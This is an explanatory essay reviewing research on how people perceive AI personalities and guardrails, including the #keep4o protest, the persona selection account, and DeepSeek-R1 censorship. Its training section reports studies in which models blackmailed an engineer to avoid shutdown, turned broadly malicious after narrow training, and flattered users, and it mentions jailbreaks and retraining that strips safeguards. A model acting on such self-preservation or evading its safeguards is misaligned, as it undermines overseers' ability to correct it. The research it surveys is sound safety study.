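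Contact with a chatbot can probably make people see either more or less of a mind in it. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research in which reading as few as three answers from a language model raised the mental capacities people attributed to it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression in a chatbot's text did more to make it seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. But the same cue made some respondents more likely to see consciousness and others less. A developer who trains a chatbot to talk about its feelings might therefore convince some users that it is conscious and make others more doubtful.

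### The same facts with different verbs

Critics worry that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 US adults who had no background in computing, most of whom had used a chatbot. Participants read seven or eight pages of extracts from real articles, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The two language model groups had 175 and 162 people, and the two recommendation system groups had 191 and 190.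 A fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings about AI.

Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the wording has an effect, divided by the probability if it has none. Its inverse measures the evidence for no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot provide. The researchers treat a factor above 3 in either direction as moderate evidence, one above 10 as strong, and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

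With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors from about 4 to 9. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. Two earlier studies that the paper cites also found that human-like or trust-related wording had no overall effect on judgments of AI products.

The result is less certain for language models alone. The evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six, including loss of human control and the AI's own responsibility for harm. A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues took an eighth of the answer scale as a small but meaningful effect. When they halved that size as a check, only two of the seven outcomes still passed the threshold of 3. So the experiment makes it unlikely that human-like wording has a sizable immediate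 effect on opinions about language models, but it can't exclude a small one. They note that small effects could matter if millions of people read such wording for years.

In the fifth group, a single reading session changed people's views. Participants read extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers; and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which a model resorted to blackmail. Afterward, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

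On loss of control, the factor was 0.68, which is inconclusive, even though the packet dealt with that danger. The questionnaire may be the reason. Before reading, participants considered fairly mild statements, such as that humans may become overly reliant on AI. Afterward they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. As one would expect, average agreement fell in every group. On the five-point scale, it fell by about 0.7 points among people who had read about recommendation systems, by 0.3 to 0.4 among those who had read about language models, and by only 0.14 among those who had read the warnings. The warnings may well have increased concern about losing control relative to the other groups, but Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison.

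Participants also wrote a short description of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the phrases that described the chatbot in human terms. The paper reports "strong evidence" that the warnings increased this count, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds. The paper calls a slightly larger factor, 2.893, weak evidence in the next paragraph. Either the number or the label must be wrong, and the paper's detailed tables omit this result. The claim that alarming texts lead people to describe AI in more human terms currently lacks support.

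### Why the two experiments can both be right

Chen and colleagues found that a short video changed beliefs about AI, while Hou and colleagues found that wording made almost no difference. This is most likely because the message matters more than the choice of verbs. The companion video presented the idea that language models can be social partners, and viewers partly accepted it. Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the claims in their articles the same. People have said for decades that a slow computer is "thinking", so readers may not draw any conclusion from the verb.

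Research on metaphors for crime fits this explanation. Cheng and colleagues describe experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city supported rehabilitation more, and punishment less, than people who read about it as a beast preying on the city. Those two metaphors suggest different remedies, while changing "the model answers" to "the model outputs an answer" doesn't.

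Hou and colleagues did not ask participants whether AI has feelings or intentions, so their human-like wording could have shifted those beliefs undetected. Chen and colleagues did ask, and found a modest shift, but it had little effect on whether people accepted Theta's answers. A message may therefore change what people say about an AI's mind without much effect on their other opinions and habits. Neither team followed participants beyond a single session.

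### Films and news as sources of belief

The metaphor study offers weak evidence that people get their ideas about AI from films. In that study, 8% of responses compared AI to a robot, and some of these mentioned the Terminator, the killing machine of the film series. But someone who already fears AI might mention the Terminator because it is the example everyone knows. Films about dangerous robots were also familiar long before 2023, so they can't easily explain why metaphors became warmer and more human over the following months. They might still supply the images people use when something else alarms them.

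The timing of changes in public opinion is more suggestive of an effect from news coverage. Between the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, ChatGPT came out, AI received far more public attention, and Americans came to see more mind in AI and feel more threatened by it. But millions of people also tried a chatbot in those years, and comparing two dates cannot separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of using one. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected have the same problem, because companies were releasing new models and more people were using them during the study.

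The warning packet is better evidence because the researchers decided who would read it. It shows that such material can change opinions of AI, at least for a few minutes. However, the newspaper article was only one of three texts, so the experiment can't show how much the article contributed. Participants were also unusually attentive. The researchers paid them $16.50, gave them a short test after each article, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right. People who glance at a headline about rogue AI read much less closely, although they may see another one the next day.

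## Where an AI's personality comes from

People have little reason to explain a chatbot's personality until it changes. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold and protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Their posts show what people believe after months of use, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't do.

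Wu (2026) gives a timeline of the half-year dispute in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. In September, it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. It announced on January 29, 2026, that it would withdraw GPT-4o, and retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

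### A companion, a tool or a censored model

The protesters differed on what they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14, 2025, with two researchers coding every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fit none of the study's ten codes, so neither view was universal, even among people using the hashtag.

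Users who had lost a companion wrote as if in mourning. One had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote that using a new model was "seriously like meeting a new person". OpenAI had encouraged this way of talking a little by asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5.

Others saw GPT-4o as a tool they had spent months learning to use. Someone who relied on it in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Such a user can think GPT-5 is smarter and still find it worse for their work, because their prompts and habits fitted the old model's quirks. They don't need to believe the model has a mind to object to losing it.

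Other users thought OpenAI was interfering with the model. They objected to routing, which passes a conversation to another model, and to safety mechanisms they blamed for stiff or less capable replies. They had a point about routing, since from September someone who had selected GPT-4o and felt it had suddenly turned formal may have been reading a reply from a different model. The posts can't show whether OpenAI was censoring these users or protecting vulnerable ones.

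Wu measured how common these views were in a larger collection of 61,846 original posts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts by users' reasons and demands. A post could count toward more than one category.

| Question | Answer | Share of posts that gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why keep GPT-4o? | trust, or a continuing relationship | 37% |
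| | the style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| | users' rights | 29% |
| | no equivalent replacement | 28% |
| | public value or social ethics | 25% |
| | personal support and shared history | 11% |
| What should happen? | OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| | users should keep or regain access | 42% |
| | OpenAI should stop or reverse changes to the model's behavior | 21% |
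| | users should have more control over which model they use | 20% |
| | people should stop stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| | OpenAI should compensate users or offer other redress | 1% |

People gave different reasons for different demands. Among posts about the rights or welfare of people or AI, 41% cited trust or a relationship with GPT-4o, compared with only 12% of posts opposing changes to the model's behavior. Posts opposing changes more often argued that no other model was equivalent (39%) or praised GPT-4o's style and quality (30%).

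These percentages are provisional. Wu has checked the coding of reasons against one human coder on a sample of 200 posts. For the main categories, the human's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands. The 6,270 accounts posted nearly ten times each on average, so a few very active accounts may have a large effect on the percentages. Because a protest hashtag attracts protesters, neither study can show how ChatGPT's users felt in general.

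Lai also tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to talk about rights. Rights language appeared in 15% of the 1,410 posts that mentioned choice little or not at all, and in 15% of the 41 that explicitly mentioned losing it. It appeared in 52% of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Lai concludes that the coercive removal of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest, but that 52% is only 16 posts, and people already thinking about their rights might be more likely to use a word like "forced". Lai concedes that the data show associations rather than causes.

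Posts with coercive words were no more likely than others to mention friendship or grief, so the demand for choice may not have depended on seeing GPT-4o as a companion. A user who saw it as a well-tuned tool could make the same demand.

### Does attachment turn people against regulation?

Naito argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) that attachment to a model makes people less willing to accept changes to it, including changes for safety. On this view, companies and regulators can easily alter a popular chatbot only for a short time, before users come to experience any change as the loss of a companion.

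Naito compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts, most of them from X, from two days in August 2025. Attachment appeared in 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%), so the odds of a post expressing attachment were almost six times as high in Japanese. Naito attributes the gap to culture, citing research that found people in East Asia tend to see themselves as more interdependent than people in the West do. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company.

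The coding may have exaggerated the gap of 40 percentage points between the languages, because Naito put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. But the coding probably can't account for a gap that large. The cultural explanation is much less certain than the gap itself, since Naito did not measure how people saw themselves, and people who post about chatbots on X may differ between the two languages in many other ways.

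The link to regulation is weaker still. Naito didn't measure anyone's acceptance of regulation or compare how attached and unattached users responded to the same safety measure. The event was also a company's product decision, which no regulator had ordered. Naito compares the episode with three earlier ones, including the companion app Replika's restrictions on role-play in 2023, and reports a worse backlash where attachment was high. But these are a few illustrative cases, and Naito doesn't explain the basis for rating attachment "high" or "low".

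Wu's figures also give some reason to doubt the mechanism. About a fifth of the posts that made demands opposed changes to the model's behavior, including safety changes, but few of those mentioned a relationship. Attached users may also want more regulation of some kinds. Someone grieving for Rui could oppose a new safety measure and still favor a law requiring companies to give notice before they retire a model.

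### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models were less empathetic. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 ten-turn conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A program scored each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

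| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), but the other two were. The starkest difference came in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users noticed a real change but mistook it for a loss of empathy.

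This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, so the test did not cover the full GPT-5 that many protesters were complaining about. Every model's system prompt also included the instruction "Be warm, helpful, and honest", which could have hidden a difference in how warm the models are without it. The average scores were close to the top of the scale, leaving little room for one model to stand out. The scoring program belongs to a company that the first author founded, and nobody has yet compared its scores with human ratings. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the models were equal, although the newer models' slightly higher averages are evidence against a large decline on this measure.

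Keeman and Keeman define empathy as recognizing, validating and reflecting a person's emotional state, but the users may have meant something else by the word. A user who calls a chatbot cold might miss its jokes, its enthusiasm or its habit of agreeing with them. According to Wu, OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and presented less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. So OpenAI had partly intended a change close to the one users were complaining about.

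Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remember high points, and that GPT-4o produced more of them because its replies varied more. Its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63), but o4-mini's varied most (0.81), and o4-mini has no comparable following. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to how few people chatted with o4-mini. That is plausible, but they had no human participants, so they could not test what anyone remembered.

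### How training favors one character

The protesters' explanations raise a technical question. If GPT-4o had a personality that GPT-5 lacked, where was it? In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an answer that builds on several years of other researchers' work. The three work at Anthropic, and most of their examples come from its Claude models. They describe a persona as a character that a model can simulate.

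A model learns many personas in pretraining because the text it has to predict is full of people. Suppose a story has Linda asking David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To predict what he writes, the model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. It learns other kinds of character from forum arguments, political speeches and novels about robots.

Developers then arrange text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model continue the Assistant's part. Even before post-training, a model can do this passably. In one early method, developers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, and the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Post-training makes such replies more likely without the samples. According to the persona account, it does this mainly by refining one character, the Assistant, using material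 the model already had.

Context can still shift the character during a conversation. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. Certain conversations, including emotional ones, moved the models away from the assistant end. The direction also existed in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters. The long, intimate chats in which #keep4o users grew attached to GPT-4o are the kind that can draw a model away from its default character.

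The account also explains some behavior that no developer would choose. A Claude model running a vending business once told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model was drawing on people who write about making deliveries, and those people usually have bodies. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, grants that developers train some human-likeness into chatbots, as when Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational and warm. But Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards expressions of distress, which Claude models also produce.

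### A toy mixture of personas

One can write the idea as a mixture. Each persona *k* has a share *s*ₖ, and the shares add up to 1. The probability of a reply is then the average of what each persona would say, weighted by its share:

*P*(reply) = *s*₁ × *P*(reply | persona 1) + *s*₂ × *P*(reply | persona 2) + …

A training example changes the shares. The personas that were more likely to produce it gain, and the others lose, as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

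new share = old share × *P*(example | persona) ÷ *P*(example)

Here *P*(example) is the probability that the whole mixture gave to the example.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a model contains only two personas, a careful programmer with a 95% share and a careless one with a 5% share. Someone trains the model on three pieces of code with security holes. The careless persona would write each piece with probability 0.3 and the careful persona with probability 0.1, so the careless persona is three times as likely to write each piece.

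After the first example, the careless persona's share is 0.05 × 0.3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 14%. The second example raises it to 32% and the third to 59%. Odds give the same result with less arithmetic. The careless persona starts at odds of 1 to 19, and each example triples them, so after three examples they are 27 to 19.

Suppose someone asks this model about medicine. If the careful persona gives reckless medical advice 1% of the time and the careless one 40% of the time, the training raises the model's overall rate from about 3% to about 24%. The training examples had nothing to do with medicine, but they made the careless persona more likely to answer, and that persona is careless about other things too.

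A prompt can shift the shares by the same arithmetic, but only temporarily, while training shifts them for good.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported a real case of this in 2025. They trained language models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behavior that conflicts with what the developer or user intended, and here it emerged in areas the training had not covered.

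The finding makes more sense if training changes which character the model plays than if it only adds habits one at a time. People who secretly put security holes in other people's code are more likely than average to be malicious. Marks and colleagues list malice as only one of several explanations for such an example. The programmer might also be incompetent or sarcastic, and training would make the model more likely to play those characters too.

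A variation on the experiment provides better evidence. Researchers kept the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, and the resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. If the code itself caused the misalignment, changing the request should have made little difference. In the toy example, both programmers would now write insecure code because someone had asked them to, so the examples would be equally likely under both and the careless persona would stay at 5%.

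Miles Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled it. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened the pattern and less when they suppressed it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its pretraining text. This suggests that the later training brought out a type of character the model had already learned. It also means that a little more training could give GPT-4o, which some users loved for its warmth, a very different character.

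The characters in a model's training text include fictional AIs. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in the goal as "making paperclips". This comes from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make as many paperclips as possible, and it's hard to imagine post-training that would reward such a goal. Films and stories may therefore affect AI through the training text as well as through public opinion. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding descriptions of AI to pretraining data, and found that the assistant behaved better after training on more descriptions of well-behaved AI and worse after training on more descriptions of malign AI.

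### Can developers train a good character?

The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* defines character training as post-training designed to build traits, values and manner into a model's weights. It uses the same methods as other post-training. For example, developers may remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data, or generate new data in the manner they want. As of mid-2026, researchers had published little about character training, because most of the work happens inside the leading companies.

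*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic tried to change its models' behavior. The company had found that models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

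They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation in every example, but now it usually explained why. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a training set almost three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to match the constitution the company wrote for it, the rate rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

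Another drawback of training on cases that resembled the test was that it improved the test results but not the model's behavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. But in unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

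The mixture can explain this with some added assumptions. An assistant that refuses to blackmail someone might be decent, or it might suspect a test. If both characters are equally likely to refuse, training on a refusal doesn't change their relative shares. But the decent character is more likely to explain honestly why blackmail is wrong, so training on such an explanation increases its relative share. Kutasov and colleagues suggest more simply that the advice dataset taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

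They also think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on the expectations it learned in pretraining. A prompt about an AI facing shutdown resembles the start of a dramatic story, and in many such stories the AI behaves badly. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behavior seemed to be partly tied to the character called Claude.

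The results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and most of the experiments used older models. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey, who also co-wrote the persona account, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training carries over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on it.

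The simplest version of the mixture doesn't easily explain why training on bad code had broad effects while training on good behavior in a dilemma had narrow ones, since the same arithmetic applies to both. Adding another persona, such as an assistant that suspects a test, can always explain the difference. But an account that can add a persona for every surprising result predicts little unless researchers can find that persona inside the model, as Miles Wang and colleagues did.

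### Doubts about the persona account

The toy example assumes that training only reweights characters the model already has, which Marks and colleagues themselves think is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Small models trained on difficult chess puzzles, for instance, seem to acquire new abilities. A real model also has no list of personas with a percentage next to each.

It is also uncertain whether anything besides the persona has goals. Researchers sometimes compare a language model to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The opposite view is that the model is like a computer running a simulation in which only the characters have goals.

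Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, the model might learn a simple mechanism that switches personas whenever a user seems bored. The chatbot would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it, and studying its personality would not reveal this.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to interpret on any of these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask about dice if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model had to write the rest of the user's message, including the result of the flip. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the pretrained version typically gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences affected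 the result even though the Assistant wasn't speaking. This might mean that the persona influences text outside its own lines, or that the model has acquired preferences of its own. The researchers don't think their observations settle the matter.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, object that a persona is only a surface layer. Two equally helpful assistants could give opposite advice about forgiving a friend if one treats people as basically good and the other as selfish. The researchers gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models answered more bleakly than the human comparison group. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant hardly changed its answers, which supports the idea that a model's worldview lies deeper than its assigned role.

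Another of their findings fits less well with their suggestion that pretraining may determine a worldview more than post-training does. When they compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the pretrained version's answers were mostly within the human range and the post-trained version's were clearly bleaker. Post-training had apparently changed the worldview too, although that is supposedly the deeper layer. In the abstract, they write that "base models" have a more positive outlook, but they compared only this one pair.

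### A stable self and a company's dial

Many #keep4o posts imply that GPT-4o had a stable self. Others treat personality as a setting that the company adjusts. Each of these folk theories gets some things right that the other gets wrong.

The user who insisted that Rui could not exist without GPT-4o was right in an important sense, because the model's fixed weights helped produce Rui's manner. GPT-5 would have produced a different manner from the same instructions and saved conversations. A self also seems a natural explanation for a character that people recognize from day to day. If personality were only a setting in the app, users should have been able to recreate GPT-4o by asking GPT-5 to be warmer.

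But the same weights served everyone else who used GPT-4o, including people who found it annoying. Rui's distinctive traits came from the conversation, the user's instructions and whatever the product had saved. Rui's personality was also less stable than it seemed, since an emotional conversation can shift a model's character temporarily and a small amount of training can shift it permanently. Retirement is also not much like death, because withdrawing access to a model does not destroy its weights. OpenAI was therefore able to bring GPT-4o back within days in August 2025.

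The image of a dial fits these facts better. OpenAI chose when to replace GPT-4o, when to route a conversation to another model, and which habits to discourage in GPT-5. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues that found something like real dials: directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. The researchers could raise or lower a trait by adjusting these directions. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) describes a study in which users chose a chatbot's traits for different tasks. Most noticed the intended change, and one felt that more "decency" turned the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful". Others noticed no consistent difference.

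The image of a dial misleads people by suggesting that a company gets the personality it asks for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable, and withdrew the update. Changing one trait can also disturb another, as emergent misalignment shows, and a behavior that developers fix in their tests can persist elsewhere. A user who pictures a dial may assume the company intended every odd reply, including those that surprised it.

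Most of what the #keep4o users demanded does not depend on which picture of AI personality is correct. A company can give notice before it retires a model, or disclose that another model is answering, whether users are losing a friend or a tool. But demands for a particular personality, such as a law requiring chatbots to be politically neutral or less flattering, depend on developers being able to adjust a chatbot's personality, and their control over it is still unreliable.

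## What people take AI guardrails to be

People often call an AI's safeguards guardrails. A guardrail on a road is a separate barrier, and the road would be the same without it. Many people seem to imagine a chatbot similarly, as a neutral machine with a thin layer of refusals and good manners that the company could remove.

Lin calls it a misconception that guardrails sit on top of a neutral model, since post-training changes the model's own weights. The model wasn't neutral beforehand either, because its training text already favored some norms and left things out. People who believe in a neutral core may think that a model without refusals would tell them the plain truth. They may also assume that safety training is easy to undo and has no side effects, although it can affect a model's style and the subjects it covers.

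Lin calls this view common but cites no survey that measures it. It was the only one of Lin's six misconceptions not found in the AI policies of scientific publishers, though those policies say little about fine-tuning. Some of the #keep4o users who accused OpenAI of censoring GPT-4o probably held a similar view, but their posts can't show how widespread it is.

### Five kinds of guardrail

People who picture guardrails as a removable layer are wrong about refusals that a model learned in training, but nearly right about some other safeguards that are also called guardrails. The times in this table are rough estimates.

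| Guardrail | Who can change it | How fast | What a user may see when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | the developer, or anyone who has the weights | days to months, since it takes more training and testing | the model declines a harmless request, slants its answer or helps with something dangerous |
| System prompt | the company that offers the chatbot | minutes | the chatbot's manner or forbidden topics change overnight, or it ignores its instructions |
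| External filter | the company that runs the service | hours to weeks | an answer disappears halfway, or a stock message or a weaker model's reply takes its place |
| Access limit | the developer, sometimes with a government | at once, though vetting applicants takes longer | a model is missing from the menu, or the wrong person gets in |
| Legal rule | legislators, regulators and courts | often years, but an order can take effect within days | a service goes offline, or companies carry on as before |

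Three of these appeared together in the summer of 2026. In early June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, whose safety classifiers passed risky-looking requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The US government then imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. By July 1 the model was back with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

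Many users were convinced that the returning model had become dumber. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, recounts how an outside testing company found within a day that the weights were the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. These users made the opposite mistake to the one Lin describes, since they blamed the model for the effects of a layer that really was separate.

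Their mistake was understandable. Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered, and it expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows that the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 reached 100% on one programming test, and reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

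Only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity classifiers. This is about as close as a commercial product comes to the popular picture of a removable safety layer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. But Mythos went through the same post-training as Fable, which gave both of them Claude's character and values, so removing the classifiers doesn't expose a neutral core. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 also describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", so some remain.

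External filters also have drawbacks. In Anthropic's comparison of the two 5.1 versions, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. According to paddo, Fable lost those points because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Censorship in DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders usually struggle to tell whether a refusal comes from a model's weights or from a filter. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception because the Chinese company DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without the company's app.

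Lin describes filters on the company's servers that monitor the user's prompts and the model's replies in the official app. They can interrupt or overwrite an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the political status of Taiwan. If these filters were the only censorship, people could avoid it by running the model on their own machines.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1 still censored political answers when people ran it privately. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored. Because they kept only questions that R1 censored, the collection can't show how often R1 censors political questions in general.

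Dropping the unsafe questions was important because a refusal on a Chinese topic is not enough to show political censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had censored about 83% of an older collection of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics, and Naseh and colleagues found that many of those prompts asked for something harmful.

Of the censored answers found in R1, 97.3% were stock replies favorable to China and only 2.7% were open refusals. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. With both kinds of answer, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out first. A user who thinks of guardrails as refusals would miss nearly all of this censorship, and so would a researcher who counted only refusals.

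Refusal counts can also mislead readers about political control, because models can refuse different things. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, more than DeepSeek's 2.5% in English, but DeepSeek's refusals included topics such as freedom of speech in China.

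The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put finance questions to eight models from Chinese companies and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, refused nothing, but the researchers reached it through an intermediary and warn that its developer's own service might have filtered the questions.

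Outside groups have since changed R1's weights. Lin describes altered versions that answer political questions and keep most of the original's scores on other tests. The search company Perplexity released its own version and reports in *R1 1776* that further training removed the Chinese Communist Party's censorship while maintaining the model's reasoning abilities. The evidence comes from Perplexity's own testing on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models as judges.

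Lin concludes that R1's censorship is neither a thin mask nor an "immutable essence". It is clearly not immutable, since outsiders changed it. But a defender of the mask picture could object that if R1 could lose its censorship and still do mathematics, the two must have been fairly separate, even inside the same weights.

That point about R1's abilities is fair, but it doesn't support the idea of a neutral core. Perplexity had to decide what a good answer about Taiwan would be and train the model toward it, rather than uncover an answer hidden in R1. The company calls the result "unbiased", but named it after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

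A company that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over the model's safeguards, including ones that most people would want to keep. Anyone who has the weights can weaken the model's trained refusals and run it without the developer's filters. With a closed model, the company keeps that control, but outsiders usually can't tell which safeguard produced a given reply.

### How people react to a refusal

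The kind of refusal may matter more to most users than its technical source. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) with 480 US participants, who gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant asked each of four simulated chatbots two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a harmful motive assigned by the researchers. For instance, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people.

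GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Each participant saw four kinds of refusal once each, and full answers to the other four questions:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- partial compliance, a vague or incomplete answer that did not mention holding anything back

Participants preferred full answers to every kind of refusal, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Among the refusals, they liked flat ones least and partial compliance most. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Giving a reason for refusing helped somewhat, especially with how transparent the chatbot seemed.

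The assigned motive had a negligible effect on ratings overall, but participants given a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those given a harmless one. This may be weak evidence of how real wrongdoers react, because the participants were only playing a part and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in character. Each exchange was also a single question and answer, so participants could not rephrase a question or argue with the chatbot.

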